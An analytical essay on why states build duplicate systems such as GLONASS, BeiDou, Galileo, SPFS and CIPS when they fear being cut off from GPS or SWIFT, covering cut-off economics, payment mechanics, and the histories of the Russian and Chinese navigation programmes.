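# Duplicate systems built after threats of exclusion from shared infrastructure

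## Why a state builds a second system when one already exists

States rely on much infrastructure that other states own or control. Ships, phones and power grids around the world get their position or time from the Global Positioning System (GPS), a satellite system run by the US military. Banks in more than 200 countries and territories send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium. A state may fear a cut-off, in which whoever controls such a system denies a user some or all of it. The state can respond by building a duplicate, a second system that does the same job, so that it can do without the first. Russia, China and the European Union each run their own satellite navigation system (GLONASS, BeiDou and Galileo), and Russia and China each have a payment network (SPFS and CIPS). Governments that depend on foreign AI chips and models now face the same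 choice. The members of a joint AI project, a proposed programme in which several governments own and oversee the development of the most capable models, would face it too.

Price alone gives states little reason to build duplicate systems. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) promised GPS to users worldwide free of charge, and it is still free. SWIFT charges about 3.5 euro cents a message, based on the 13.4 billion messages on its main service and €473.7 million of traffic revenue reported in Swift's *Annual review 2024*. Dividing all of SWIFT's revenue that year by the same number of messages gives only about 8 cents. Savings on fees could not pay for a constellation of satellites, so the reason must be what a system's owner can do to its users.

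### Watching the traffic and closing the chokepoint

The standard account comes from two political scientists, Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*. The title is their term for a state using its control of a network's central points to spy on or coerce others. Each new user makes a network more useful to the others (the network effect), so newcomers tend to join the largest one, and traffic ends up passing through a few hubs without anyone having to plan them as weapons. SWIFT itself began in 1973 as something close to a hedge, meaning spending now to limit the loss from a later cut-off. European banks and some American ones worried about depending on a messaging system that a single New York bank had developed. About 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT in 1977. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it, and dependence on SWIFT had itself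 become a concern.

Control of a hub gives a state two powers. The first, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, is the power to read what passes through the hub. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records and trace terrorist money, and SWIFT found it hard to refuse because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. The second, the chokepoint effect, is the power to cut off users who cannot avoid the hub. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure and itself worried about Iran's nuclear programme, banned messaging services to sanctioned Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them.

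To monitor others through a network or cut them off from it, a government needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it. Monitoring requires the authority to make companies hand over records, while cutting others off requires the authority to make companies turn customers away, which comes from a different body of law. The United States had plenty of authority to conduct surveillance over the internet but little to make companies refuse customers, and several administrations also thought an open internet served American interests. It therefore used the internet for surveillance and mostly did not cut anyone off.

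The jurisdiction condition is less strict in practice, because a state can get much of the same control over a hub by threatening to punish it. Farrell and Newman thought the United States might struggle to act against SWIFT in the face of concerted European opposition, since SWIFT is based in Belgium. Yet they also record that in 2018, after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions under threat of American sanctions, even though the EU wanted Iranian banks kept on. SWIFT said it did so to protect the stability of the financial system.

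Their theory also has a limit when applied to navigation. A GPS receiver sends nothing back to the satellites, so the operator cannot learn who is using the signal or where, and can only deny access to it.

### How a receiver finds its position, and how the United States could spoil it

Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts a message with its location and the exact time of sending. The receiver subtracts that time from the arrival time and multiplies the result by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. In an example from UNAVCO's *Decoding the GPS Signal*, a signal that takes 70 milliseconds to arrive has travelled about 21,000 kilometres.

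One such distance places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around the satellite. Two spheres meet in a circle, and a third cuts the circle at two points, one of which, as ESA's *How does it work?* notes, can usually be discarded because it lies far out in space. That would settle the matter if the receiver had a perfect clock. It has a cheap one, and a clock wrong by a millionth of a second puts every distance out by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown and takes in a fourth satellite. For each satellite *i* it has an equation:

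√((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c·b = dᵢ

Here x, y and z are the receiver's position, xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ the satellite's, c the speed of light, b the clock error and dᵢ the measured distance. Four equations give the four unknowns. They also give the receiver an accurate time, and phone networks and electricity grids use GPS for this rather than for position.

Under a policy called Selective Availability, the operators of GPS made civilian positions less accurate by putting small deliberate errors into the satellites' clocks and the orbit data they broadcast to the public. A clock error of a third of a microsecond changes the measured distance to a satellite by 100 metres, and civilian accuracy in that period was around 100 metres, according to heise online's *25 years ago*. The practice stopped just after midnight, Washington time, on May 2, 2000. According to the US government's page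 *Selective Availability*, ordinary receivers then became accurate to 10 to 20 metres or better, and in 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature.

The end of Selective Availability in May 2000 gave foreign defence ministries limited reassurance. Selective Availability had degraded the signal for civilians everywhere, including Americans, which made it hard to justify keeping on. In his statement ending it, Clinton said the United States had shown it could deny GPS region by region when its security required. A regional cut-off is easier to order because it spares everyone outside the war zone. Chinese suspicions that GPS had failed their missiles near Taiwan in 1996 were about this kind of denial, so ending Selective Availability did not address them.

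### What SWIFT does in a payment

Suppose a furniture importer in Istanbul owes $50,000 to a workshop in Hanoi. The importer's bank takes the money from the importer's account. It has no account with the Hanoi bank, but it keeps dollars at a correspondent bank in New York. It sends the correspondent a SWIFT message telling it to debit those dollars and pay them to the Hanoi bank's account at a second New York bank. The first New York bank makes the debit and now owes the second one $50,000, in addition to many other debts the two owe each other. Working out what they owe each other is called clearing, and transferring the money, for instance between their accounts at the Federal Reserve, is called settlement. The second New York bank then credits the Hanoi bank and notifies it with another message, and the Hanoi bank credits the workshop.

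SWIFT carried the payment instruction at one end and the notice at the other, but no money went through it. Swift's own review describes the network as "neither a payment nor a settlement system". The CPMI, a committee of central banks that studies payments, notes that a single transaction may need a chain of several intermediary banks. The historian Schenk (2024) finds in *Moving money* that, despite new technology, final settlement still runs through accounts that banks hold with one another, a framework from the nineteenth century.

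A country can lose access to payment messaging or to the accounts its banks hold abroad. If its banks lose only messaging, they can send instructions some other way, more slowly and with more mistakes, as banks did by telex before SWIFT. If they lose the accounts, they have nothing to send instructions about. This can happen without any formal order. CPMI's *Correspondent banking* (2016) found that banks were dropping foreign partners in places they thought too risky, partly to avoid penalties. A duplicate of SWIFT, such as the one Russia had ready when several of its banks lost access in 2022, replaces the messaging but does not protect the accounts.

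### When a duplicate pays

The choice resembles buying insurance, and a simple rule captures most of it. A duplicate pays when

p × L × s > C

where p is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, L the loss it would cause, s the share of that loss the duplicate would avoid, and C the yearly cost of the duplicate, with construction spread over its working life.

*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher et al., 2019), an RTI International study for the US government, drew on nearly 200 experts to estimate the loss from a 30-day GPS outage. It put the cost to the American economy at about $1 billion a day, rising to as much as $1.5 billion a day in the spring planting season. O'Connor and colleagues consider the estimate too low; it covers ten sectors and leaves out defence. The estimate also assumes that GLONASS, Galileo and BeiDou fail at the same time.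 This overstates the loss from a cut-off of GPS alone today, because many receivers could switch to another constellation, but the assumption is reasonable for a state that has no other system it trusts.

Take a country with an economy the size of America's and a 30-day cut-off, so that L is $30 billion. Assume, purely for round numbers, that a duplicate would avoid 80% of the loss and cost $1 billion a year. If the chance of a cut-off is 2% a year, the duplicate saves 0.02 × 30 × 0.8, or $0.48 billion a year on average, and is not worth building. It breaks even at a chance of 4.2%, which means one such cut-off every 24 years. The answer moves a great deal with the size of the economy and the length of the cut-off:

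| Economy | Length of cut-off | Loss | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the US | 30 days | $30 billion | 4.2% |
| Size of the US | 180 days | $180 billion | 0.7% |
| A tenth of the US | 30 days | $3 billion | 42% |
| A tenth of the US | 180 days | $18 billion | 6.9% |

The 180-day rows are based on a constant daily loss, which is doubtful. O'Connor and colleagues expect some losses to grow as unattended clocks drift, but people would also find substitutes over several months. The gap between large and small economies is more reliable. A global constellation needs about as many satellites for a small country as for a large one, so a small country would pay about as much to avoid a smaller loss. This partly explains why so few states own one, and why the Europeans built theirs together.

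RTI International's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy*, an article about the same study, argues more briefly that backups are worth building because a loss of $1 billion a day far outweighs their cost. But the cost is certain and the loss may never happen, so the comparison settles very little without p, the probability of the loss, which nobody knows.

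The rule is also too narrow, mainly because it leaves out bargaining power. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That advantage can be useful even if no one is cut off. Iran's negotiators in 2015 treated the return of their banks to SWIFT as a top priority, and the other side could ask for something in exchange. A state with a working duplicate has less need to make concessions to regain access. Its rival also gains less from cutting it off and so may not try, in which case the duplicate has lowered the probability of a cut-off (p) as well as the damage. A system that sits idle for thirty years may have helped prevent a cut-off or may have wasted money, and an outside observer can't tell which.

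The rule also fails for military use. It multiplies the average chance of being denied a signal by the average loss, but in a war both rise together, because an enemy is most likely to want to deny the signal when an army most needs it. A government might build a navigation system for its missiles alone and count any civilian benefit as a bonus.

Industrial policy and prestige are weaker reasons to build a second system. O'Connor and colleagues estimate that GPS brought the American private sector roughly $1.4 trillion in benefits between 1984 and 2017, with a range of $903 billion to $1.8 trillion. Nearly all of that value came from using the signal, which foreign firms also use free, so the figure is weak support for building a national system. A duplicate mainly adds contracts and know-how for domestic companies that make satellites, clocks and receivers. There is no agreed way to put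 a monetary value on prestige. A cabinet can still approve a project for either reason, whether or not the protection against exclusion is worth having.

### Why a payment network is harder to copy

In navigation, s depends mostly on engineering. A person whose phone can receive signals from a new satellite constellation benefits at once, even if nobody else uses it, and doesn't have to give up GPS. ESA notes that many receivers can track up to 15 satellites and that accuracy generally improves with the number used, so phone makers have a non-political reason to support the new constellation. People's phones can therefore already use the backup by the time a cut-off comes.

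A payment messaging system is useful only if the banks its members deal with also use it. SWIFT connects more than 11,500 institutions, which makes about 66 million possible pairs. A rival with 500 members has over 4% of SWIFT's membership but only about 125,000 pairs, or 0.2%. This count exaggerates the rival's handicap, since most pairs of banks never deal with each other, and a country that trades mainly with one neighbour needs mainly that neighbour's banks. Even so, a government can order only its own banks to join. The rival's usefulness also depends on foreign banks, and each of those has little reason to connect until the others do.

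A foreign bank could in principle use both SWIFT and the second network, as a phone uses two satellite constellations, but it would have to pay for the connection and the compliance work and would gain little extra business. It may also face secondary sanctions, which are penalties on third parties for dealing with a sanctioned party or using its systems. A bank that depends on dollar business will not risk those lightly. Farrell and Newman allow that the lock-in holds only while users gain more from staying than they lose, so those who control a hub can drive users away by cutting off access too often. As of 2024 there was no sign that users were leaving SWIFT in large numbers. Its traffic had more than doubled over the preceding decade, when Russia and China opened their own networks.

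## GLONASS: a Soviet system built in parallel with GPS

The Soviet Union began GLONASS before there was a working GPS to be excluded from. According to The Space Review's *The secret payloads of Russia’s Glonass navigation satellites*, the Soviet government approved the programme in December 1976, three years after GPS officially began. The first GPS satellite was launched more than a year later. The Soviet navy already had a satellite system, Tsiklon, for submarines carrying ballistic missiles, but a submarine needed several hours of observation to fix its position, which was too slow for guiding the newer missiles.

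A state planning for nuclear war with the United States would have put the chance of losing GPS in that war close to 100%, so Moscow did not need a threat of exclusion to decide to build GLONASS. That makes GLONASS a useful comparison for BeiDou and Galileo, whose builders could have kept using GPS. Its fifty-year history has also given problems time to appear.

### From 24 satellites to six

The first GLONASS launch, in October 1982, carried one satellite and two dummies because only one satellite was ready. By April 1991 the Soviet Union had launched 43 satellites, but only 12 were working when the country broke up that year. Russia continued the program and had 24 by the end of 1995, enough for worldwide coverage (18 are enough for Russia itself), but in 2001 it had about six.

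GLONASS satellites wore out quickly. *GLONASS Government Policy, Status and Modernization* (2013), a presentation by the Russian space agency Roscosmos, gives the first generation a design life of three years and an actual life of 4.5. At 4.5 years each, keeping 24 in orbit took about 5.3 new satellites a year. A Proton rocket carried three at a time, so Russia had to pay for roughly two launches a year. Its space funding fell by 80% over the 1990s, and after December 1995 it launched no navigation satellites for three years. If the satellites' ages were evenly spread, that pause would have cut the number from 24 to eight, and the few launches that followed did not make up the losses. GPS satellites lasted about ten years, so the United States would have lost about seven of 24 in the same pause.

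Availability fell more sharply than the number of satellites, because a receiver needs four satellites in view at once. Roscosmos put average availability at 18% in 2002, when the system had six or seven satellites, about a quarter of the full constellation. Typical position error was 35 metres.

Later generations of satellites last longer and carry more stable clocks. The last column below converts Roscosmos's clock stability figures into the distance error that would build up if nobody corrected the clock for a day.

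| Generation | First launch | Design life | New satellites a year to keep 24 | Error after a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS | 1982 | 3 years | 8 | 13 m |
| GLONASS-M | 2003 | 7 years | 3.4 | 2.6 m |
| GLONASS-K | 2011 | 10 years | 2.4 | 1.3–2.6 m |
| GLONASS-K2 | 2023 | 10 years | 2.4 | 0.1–0.3 m |

An 80% funding cut would have wrecked GLONASS whatever officials in Moscow thought of GPS. The collapse therefore isn't good evidence that Russia had decided it could rely on GPS, even though it came when relations with Washington had improved.

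### Three federal programmes

In August 2001 the government under Vladimir Putin started a ten-year programme to restore the constellation. Progress was slow at first. The 2007 budget set aside 11.8 billion roubles, about twice the previous year's, and officials expected 18 working satellites by the end of that year. RussianSpaceWeb's *GLONASS deployment* counts 13 after the December launch. In December 2010 three satellites fell into the Pacific because their rocket's upper stage had been loaded with too much fuel. The last of the constellation's 24 satellites was launched in October 2011. By then Putin was talking of "satellite navigation sovereignty", as The Moscow Times (2012) reported, so independence had become a rationale for a system originally built for other reasons.

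Published figures for the cost of the first programme differ. In Interfax's *Russia to invest about 60 bln rubles in GLONASS before 2020*, Sergei Ivanov, the deputy prime minister, put it at about 60 billion roubles for the period to 2010. That was about $2 billion at the time, which is also The Moscow Times's figure for ten years. The Jamestown Foundation's *GLONASS Program for 2021–2030* (2021) gives $3.2 billion, and another published total for 2001–2011 is 140.1 billion roubles, or $4.7 billion. The totals presumably include different things.

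The space agency planned to spend 330.5 billion roubles, then worth $10.53 billion, on GLONASS for 2012–2020, according to Russian Aviation's *$10,53 billion will be spent on development of GLONASS by 2020* (2011). Jamestown puts the eventual cost at $5.1 billion. The rouble lost about half its dollar value in 2014 and 2015, which probably explains much of the gap.

| Programme | Roubles | Dollars of the time | What it bought |
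|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2011 | 60 billion to 2010; 140 billion on a wider count | $2–4.7 billion | A rise from about six satellites to 24, and from 35 m accuracy to 2.8 m |
| 2012–2020 | 330.5 billion planned | $10.5 billion planned, $5.1 billion spent | A constellation kept near 24, with the move to new satellites unfinished |
| 2021–2030 | 484 billion planned | $6.55 billion planned | GLONASS-K launches and the first GLONASS-K2, so far |

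The first programme met its goals, but the second did not. An official plan summarised in UN-SPIDER's *Roscosmos* called for 22 GLONASS-K satellites by 2020 and accuracy of 0.6 metres. Jamestown reports that replacement of the older satellites slipped into the next decade because Russia lacked the technology and industrial capacity. Targets for the third programme have since shrunk. TASS's *Russia to orbit over 30 Glonass navigation satellites in 2021-2030* described a 2019 plan for 28 GLONASS-K2 satellites over the decade. Roscosmos' *GLONASS Status and Plans of Development* (2025) lists 14 for 2025–2030, after one in 2023.

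### What the law required and what chip makers did anyway

GLONASS had few civilian users while the constellation was incomplete. It was purely military until 1999, and the government lifted the last restrictions on the accurate signal only in May 2007. That month a presidential decree backed the use of GLONASS in government and critical industries. The first Russian-made GLONASS device for cars, also from 2007, was bigger and more expensive than GPS equivalents.

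Russian law brought GLONASS into cars and lorries. Every new road vehicle in Russia since 2017 has carried an ERA-GLONASS unit, which reports the vehicle's position to emergency services after a crash. Roscosmos counted 11.99 million units in January 2025. Lorries over 12 tonnes must carry a separate device for motorway tolls. Both kinds of device can also use GPS, so the mandates created a fallback without moving drivers off the American system.

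Russian pressure may have put GLONASS into phones everywhere, because chip makers sell the same design in many countries. In August 2010 Ivanov called for a 25% import duty on GPS devices that did not also support GLONASS, and the head of a large Russian conglomerate wanted them banned outright. By 2011 Qualcomm, Broadcom and other large suppliers were selling chips that used both systems.

There were strong engineering reasons to use GLONASS and GPS together. In 2010, Russia's own monitoring network measured the horizontal error that 95% of readings stayed within. It was about 4.5–7.4 metres with GLONASS alone, 2.0–8.8 metres with GPS alone and 2.4–4.7 metres with both, and the worst result improved most. The benefit is greatest where buildings hide the sky. *Developments in Modern GNSS and Its Impact on Autonomous Vehicle Architectures* (2020) cites a finding that a receiver using three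 constellations performs as well as a GPS-only receiver under an open sky, even when it sees only satellites more than 32 degrees above the horizon, which is about half the sky. GLONASS orbits also tilt further towards the poles than GPS orbits, which helps users in the far north.

Supporting GLONASS took chip makers some extra work. GPS satellites share a frequency and use different codes, while GLONASS satellites traditionally use one code on different frequencies, so a combined receiver needs a more complicated radio. The duty may have led manufacturers to add GLONASS sooner, but they would probably have started using 24 free satellites before long anyway.

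### Imported parts

*Russia claims "sovereignty" in satellite navigation* (Forrester, 2026) reported that Dmitry Bakanov, the head of Roscosmos, claimed "absolute sovereignty" for Russia in navigation in June 2026. The claim is fair for the signal, since no foreign government can switch GLONASS off, but it is much weaker for the satellites, because the newer ones used more Western electronics than the older ones.

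Sanctions after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 restricted its supply of chips that can survive radiation in space. In December 2014, the head of the company that builds the satellites said it would make nine more of the existing GLONASS-K while it finished designing the GLONASS-K2. The first GLONASS-K2, due in 2020, flew in 2023. According to IDA, an American defence research institute, the wider sanctions of 2022 forced Roscosmos to shift most spacecraft components to domestic production.

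Russia used stockpiled parts to get through the first rounds of sanctions. By 2024 it had launched only four of 11 GLONASS-K satellites ordered as early as 2016, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia’s Satellite Constellation Deteriorates, Increasing Dependency on China*. Former cosmonaut Fyodor Yurchikhin said Russia could build more only with Chinese electronics. If so, Russia has partly swapped one foreign supplier for another, though China is much less likely to join American sanctions.

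Denying a signal in a war zone takes effect at once, but cutting off the supply of satellite parts works slowly. The satellites already in orbit kept working after 2014, and Russia had years to find other suppliers. Jamestown thought further deterioration was the most likely outcome. The number of working satellites has held up so far, but this is little evidence of where the parts in the new ones came from.

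Russia still uses GPS despite having its own system. Luzin notes in *Satellites of stagnation* that both armies fighting in Ukraine use the civilian GPS signal. Roscosmos's high-accuracy service uses two constellations to get within 10 centimetres, and its corrections cover both GPS and GLONASS.

### Ground stations and the failure of April 2014

A navigation system also depends on stations that track the satellites and send them corrected clock and orbit data. For a long time, all of Russia's stations were on its own territory, so a satellite's errors could grow for hours on the far side of the Earth before a station measured them. ESA lists the stations' location among the reasons GLONASS was less accurate than GPS, along with its clocks and its smaller number of satellites.

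GLONASS, which Russia had built to guard against being cut off from GPS, failed on April 2, 2014, while GPS was still available. Its satellites broadcast wrong orbit data, and the signal was practically useless for about 12 hours. Controllers had almost no stations abroad, so they had to wait for each satellite, which circles the Earth in 11 hours and 16 minutes, to come back into range. That would explain why the failure lasted so long. Receivers that also used GPS could keep working if their software rejected the bad GLONASS measurements.

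Russia wanted GLONASS ground stations in the United States and elsewhere. In December 2013 Congress barred them from the United States unless the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence certified that they were safe. In May 2014 Dmitry Rogozin, a deputy prime minister, threatened in return to shut down 11 GPS stations in Russia. The threat gave Russia little leverage because those stations mainly served science and GPS could work without them.

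The United States worried about spying because ground stations and satellites can carry equipment unrelated to navigation. The Space Review found evidence that GLONASS-K2 satellites would carry a payload, probably for signals intelligence, to find targets for ship-launched cruise missiles. New Lines Magazine's *Western intelligence fears new Russian sat nav espionage capabilities* quotes a European intelligence source on such a system and describes a Russian push for ground stations around the world. That push continues, and RIA Novosti's *Баканов рассказал о планах расширить сеть наземных станций ГЛОНАСС в Африке* (2026) reports plans for more stations in South Africa and elsewhere in Africa.

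### Condition in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Russia had 26 navigation satellites in orbit, 24 of them in service, and Roscosmos put global availability at 99.91%. By March 2026 Russia had 28 in orbit, again with 24 in service. *Launch of a Glonass-K navigation satellite from Plesetsk* (Podvig, 2026) reports a launch in August 2026, the first since September 2025. Two more launches followed in September and November, according to *Glonass satellite in orbit* (Podvig, 2026).

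By Jamestown's count, 15 of the 26 satellites had outlived their guarantee in 2024. *GLONASS the decade of transition to CDMA signals* (2023) treats a similar figure as proof of reliability, with some justification: satellite 743, launched in November 2011 with a seven-year guarantee, was still in the constellation in January 2025. But the last GLONASS-M went up in November 2022, so every satellite of that type, of which there were 21 in early 2025, will be past its guarantee by the end of 2029. Roscosmos planned 20 new satellites for 2025–2030 and launched about five in the first two years. To meet the plan, it must launch nearly four a year from 2027 to 2030, compared with three in 2026. A repeat of the 1990s looks unlikely because these satellites last much longer, but there is little room for delays.

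Published accuracy figures for GLONASS disagree. www1.ru's *ГЛОНАСС достигнет дециметровой точности к 2030 году* (2025) gives 2.5 metres, and Military Periscope's *Global Navigation Satellite System (GLONASS)* gives 5.6 metres for early 2026. According to Dexter's *Российская спутниковая навигация станет почти в три раза точнее* (2026), Bakanov said in September 2026 that the figure was 8 metres and would improve to 2.8 metres in 2027. Some of the disagreement may come from different measures. An error of 2.8 metres at one standard deviation, the measure Roscosmos used in 2013, is about 5.6 metres at the stricter 95% level. Bakanov's target for 2027 is nonetheless the same figure Roscosmos reported for 2012.

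## BeiDou: China's answer to dependence on GPS and to its treatment in Galileo

When China approved its own navigation system in 1994, it could already use GPS for free, an option the Soviet Union did not have in 1976. Chinese writers usually explain the decision by citing two episodes in which the United States supposedly cut off GPS, to a freighter in 1993 and to missiles fired near Taiwan in 1996. If these episodes happened as described, they are rare cases of GPS actually being cut off.

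### The freighter Yinhe

In July 1993, American intelligence agencies believed that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed it for weeks, and Washington pressed Gulf states not to let it dock, until China agreed to an inspection in the Saudi port of Dammam. Van Heijst's *Spy vs. Spy* (2018), based on an interview with a former China analyst at the State Department, reports that inspectors found "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff" in the suspect container.

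The GPS part of the story comes from much later accounts. Shi Qinghao writes in The Paper, a Chinese news site, that the ship suddenly lost its satellite signal on July 23 and could not go on because the United States had switched off GPS in that part of the Indian Ocean. EurAsian Times' *"Breathing Fire" After Yinhe Embarrassment* adds that the ship lost its direction and had to anchor for 24 days. Frank Chen's *After 30 years, China's BeiDou is a GPS rival* presents American jamming as fact. At the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*, China complained about warships, aircraft and financial losses, for which it wanted $13 million. The report mentions no complaint about GPS, which would be an odd omission if the United States had cut the ship's signal.

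The United States could not have switched GPS off for one ship, because the satellites broadcast to everybody. It also could not easily have switched GPS off over one sea. A GPS satellite orbits about 20,200 kilometres up and serves some 38% of the Earth's surface at any moment, so turning off the signals from those above the Indian Ocean would have affected users from Europe to East Asia. The 100-metre error that Selective Availability then caused worldwide would not have stranded a ship on the open sea.

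Jamming was physically possible, because the Yinhe had both warships and aircraft around it. A transmitter 30 metres up a warship's mast has a line of sight of about 41 kilometres to an antenna 20 metres above the water, and one on an aircraft at 10,000 metres has about 430 kilometres. But a jammer would also have affected other ships near the Strait of Hormuz, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, and some of their crews would probably have complained.

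The Yinhe's delay can be explained without a lost GPS signal. Richards (1993), in *US thwarts 'suspicious' cargo ship*, reported on August 16 that the ship had just moved from Iranian waters to international waters off the Gulf of Oman, so its crew could still navigate. American warships were keeping it from passing the Strait, and the United Arab Emirates had refused it permission to dock. GPS was also new to Chinese seafarers. Liang and Wang (1993), in *HSD-001 Real DGPS Ocean Survey Location System*, describe their subject, which passed its official assessment in August 1992, as the first equipment in China to use GPS to position a moving vessel at sea. Ships' officers of that generation had learned to navigate by radar, radio beacons and the stars.

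According to Shi, the news from the Yinhe prompted Sun Jiadong, a satellite engineer, and Shen Rongjun, a deputy head of the defence science commission, to write to the leadership proposing a Chinese navigation system. Xinmin Weekly (2020) connects the same letter to the Gulf War of 1991 and reports that China had an outline design for the satellites by early 1993, months before the Yinhe sailed. This account also contains an error, as it gives the general who received the letter a post that the army created only in 1998. But its order of events fits better with everything else known about the programme.

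### The missiles of March 1996

The second story first appeared in November 2009, 13 years after the event, in Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*. Chan quoted an unnamed retired senior officer on the missiles that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) fired into the sea near Taiwan as a warning. The officer said the first hit its target, but "we lost track of the second and the third".

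Sources disagree about the officer's rank. *China's Alternative to GPS and its Implications for the United States* (Wilson, 2017), a staff paper for a US congressional commission, calls the officer a retired general, while The Diplomat's *The Economic and Military Impact of China's BeiDou Navigation System* says colonel. The Diplomat also dates China's decision to build its own system to 1996, two years after China had approved one. Chan's article blames the crisis on Taiwan's president calling for "state-to-state" relations with Beijing, but that formula dates from 1999, after the crisis. These discrepancies don't disprove the officer's account, but the account rests entirely on one person's memory.

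Losing GPS alone would not have sent the missiles off course, because China's short-range missiles of the time steered mainly by inertial guidance, which calculates a missile's path from its own acceleration and needs no outside signal. Missiles did land in both zones China had announced, off northern and southern Taiwan. But the officer spoke only of losing track of the missiles, and GPS could have helped with tracking, because a missile with a receiver on board can radio its position to the ground.

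American ships in the area might have jammed such a receiver, but a failed radio link, or a receiver that lost its lock on the satellites during the launch, seems at least as likely. The limits built into export-grade GPS receivers were probably not the cause, because they should have shut down the receiver on the first missile too. These receivers stop working above roughly 515 metres a second and 18 kilometres to prevent their use in missiles, and a missile with a range of several hundred kilometres exceeds both limits.

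The PLA had reason to want its own system even if it was wrong about 1996. In his 2000 statement, Clinton openly kept the option of denying GPS in a region, and the PLA cared most about Taiwan. Wilson cites a finding that the PLA had considered its dependence on a foreign system a strategic weakness since at least the mid-1980s.

### Plans from the 1980s, and the objection that GPS was free

Chen Fangyun, a radio engineer, proposed a Chinese navigation system in the 1980s. Chinese navigation officials, in remarks published in a National Academies volume, also date the first studies, which were of a two-satellite system, to that decade. A Chinese article translated by the US Air Force's National Air Intelligence Center (1995) describes the two-satellite method as already tested. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *BeiDou and Strategic Advancements in PRC Space Navigation*, the Gulf War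 turned the idea into a project and the Yinhe affair was a further catalyst. The Yinhe affair came too late to have played a larger part.

The programme also had opponents in China. *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs* (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014) describes leaders in the 1980s and 1990s who saw no need to spend scarce money replacing a service China already received free. Human spaceflight had priority in the space budget. Officials had to divert money from other programmes before BeiDou could move to building prototypes, and low funding made it hard to attract capable staff.

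Chen, Bu Qingjun of the PLA's mapping and navigation bureau, and Qian Xuesen, one of China's most influential scientists, kept the project alive by taking the case to the top leaders and building coalitions behind it. Economic growth then made the system affordable, and most of the leadership came to believe that China had to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. In the 2000s officials added a commercial argument, that the system would support new industries. Pollpeter and colleagues do not trace the leadership's change of mind to any single incident. The biggest change over those years was in how much China could afford, while the threat from GPS had hardly changed.

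The early shortage of money also shaped the design. According to Fan Benyao, the chief designer of the first satellites, quoted in Xinmin Weekly, China began with a regional system because a global one would have taken a great deal of time and money, and the users were then in China and nearby.

### A first system whose users had to transmit

Two satellites are too few for the method that GPS receivers use, so BeiDou-1 used two-way signals instead. A ground station sent a signal through the satellites, the user's terminal replied, and the station timed the round trips. These times gave the user's distance from each satellite, which placed the user on the circle where two spheres centred on the satellites meet. The station used a stored map of ground heights to find the user's point on that circle, then sent the user the position, which was accurate to about 20 metres.

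This was cheap but slow. The satellites sat in geostationary orbit, so the signal had to cover about 37,000 kilometres six times, passing through a satellite on its way to the user, back to the station, and out again with the answer. That takes about 0.74 seconds before any computing. A missile flying at 2 kilometres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in that time, so BeiDou-1 could not have replaced GPS in a fast weapon. If the PLA learned a lesson in March 1996, it can only have affected the second generation. Consistent with this, the officer in Chan's story spoke of deciding to build a global system.

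BeiDou-1 had to answer each user, which also limited how many it could serve. Its capacity was 800,000 users, and by 2012 it had 120,000. Its operator could see where each user was, which the operator of GPS cannot do. Users could also send each other text messages of up to 120 characters. Pollpeter and colleagues found that some users valued the messaging more than the positioning, and the press praised the messaging during the rescue effort after the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake.

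### A paying partner in Galileo

In October 2003, while BeiDou-1 was coming into service, China signed an agreement with the EU on Galileo, the European system, and pledged about €200 million, €70 million of it for development and the rest for deployment. A year later a Chinese government centre joined the European Commission and ESA in the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which managed the programme at the time. According to a Chinese article translated by Chinascope, the United States always had reservations about the cooperation.

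China never became a full partner in Galileo. The EU reserved for its own members the encrypted service meant for governments and security forces. Chinese firms got contracts mainly for applications and supporting equipment. At the end of 2006 the EU dissolved the joint undertaking and handed its work to an EU agency in which only EU members had seats, so China lost its formal say in decisions.

China's global ambitions for BeiDou seem to predate its grievances over Galileo. It filed for the frequencies in April 2000 with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio use. A filing takes little effort and is weak evidence of intent, but China also started work on BeiDou-2, the system's second generation, in 2004, the year it took its seat in Galileo, and continued its own programme throughout its membership. It announced an open BeiDou service in November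 2006 and launched the first second-generation satellite the following April.

The exclusion may still have affected how far China expanded BeiDou. With access to Galileo's secure service and a vote in the project, China might have kept to a regional system for longer. It might equally have built a global one anyway, since relying on a European secure service would have left the PLA dependent on foreigners again. The Europeans had little reason to share secret codes with a country that was building a rival system.

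The partners then quarrelled over radio frequencies because BeiDou's planned military signals overlapped with Galileo's encrypted one. In a conflict, European forces could not have jammed the Chinese military signal without also jamming their own. The overlap would not have stopped ordinary reception, because navigation satellites can share a frequency if they use different codes.

ITU rules give states a claim on a frequency if they file early and start transmitting within a time limit, which was seven years at the time. Europe began transmitting from a test satellite in January 2006. According to Chinese accounts, engineers received the first signal from the new BeiDou satellite on April 17, 2007, about four hours before China's filing would have lapsed. The EU wanted China to move its signals, but China refused, and the talks lasted about eight years, until the Europeans accepted in 2015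 that the two systems would share the band. If China had still been relying on Galileo, it would have had no satellite of its own in orbit to bargain with.

### From a regional to a global system

| Generation | Launches | In service | Coverage | Satellites | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeiDou-1 | 2000–2007 | 2003 | China and nearby | 2 working, plus spares | 20 m |
| BeiDou-2 | from 2007 | December 2012 | Asia-Pacific | 14 | 10 m |
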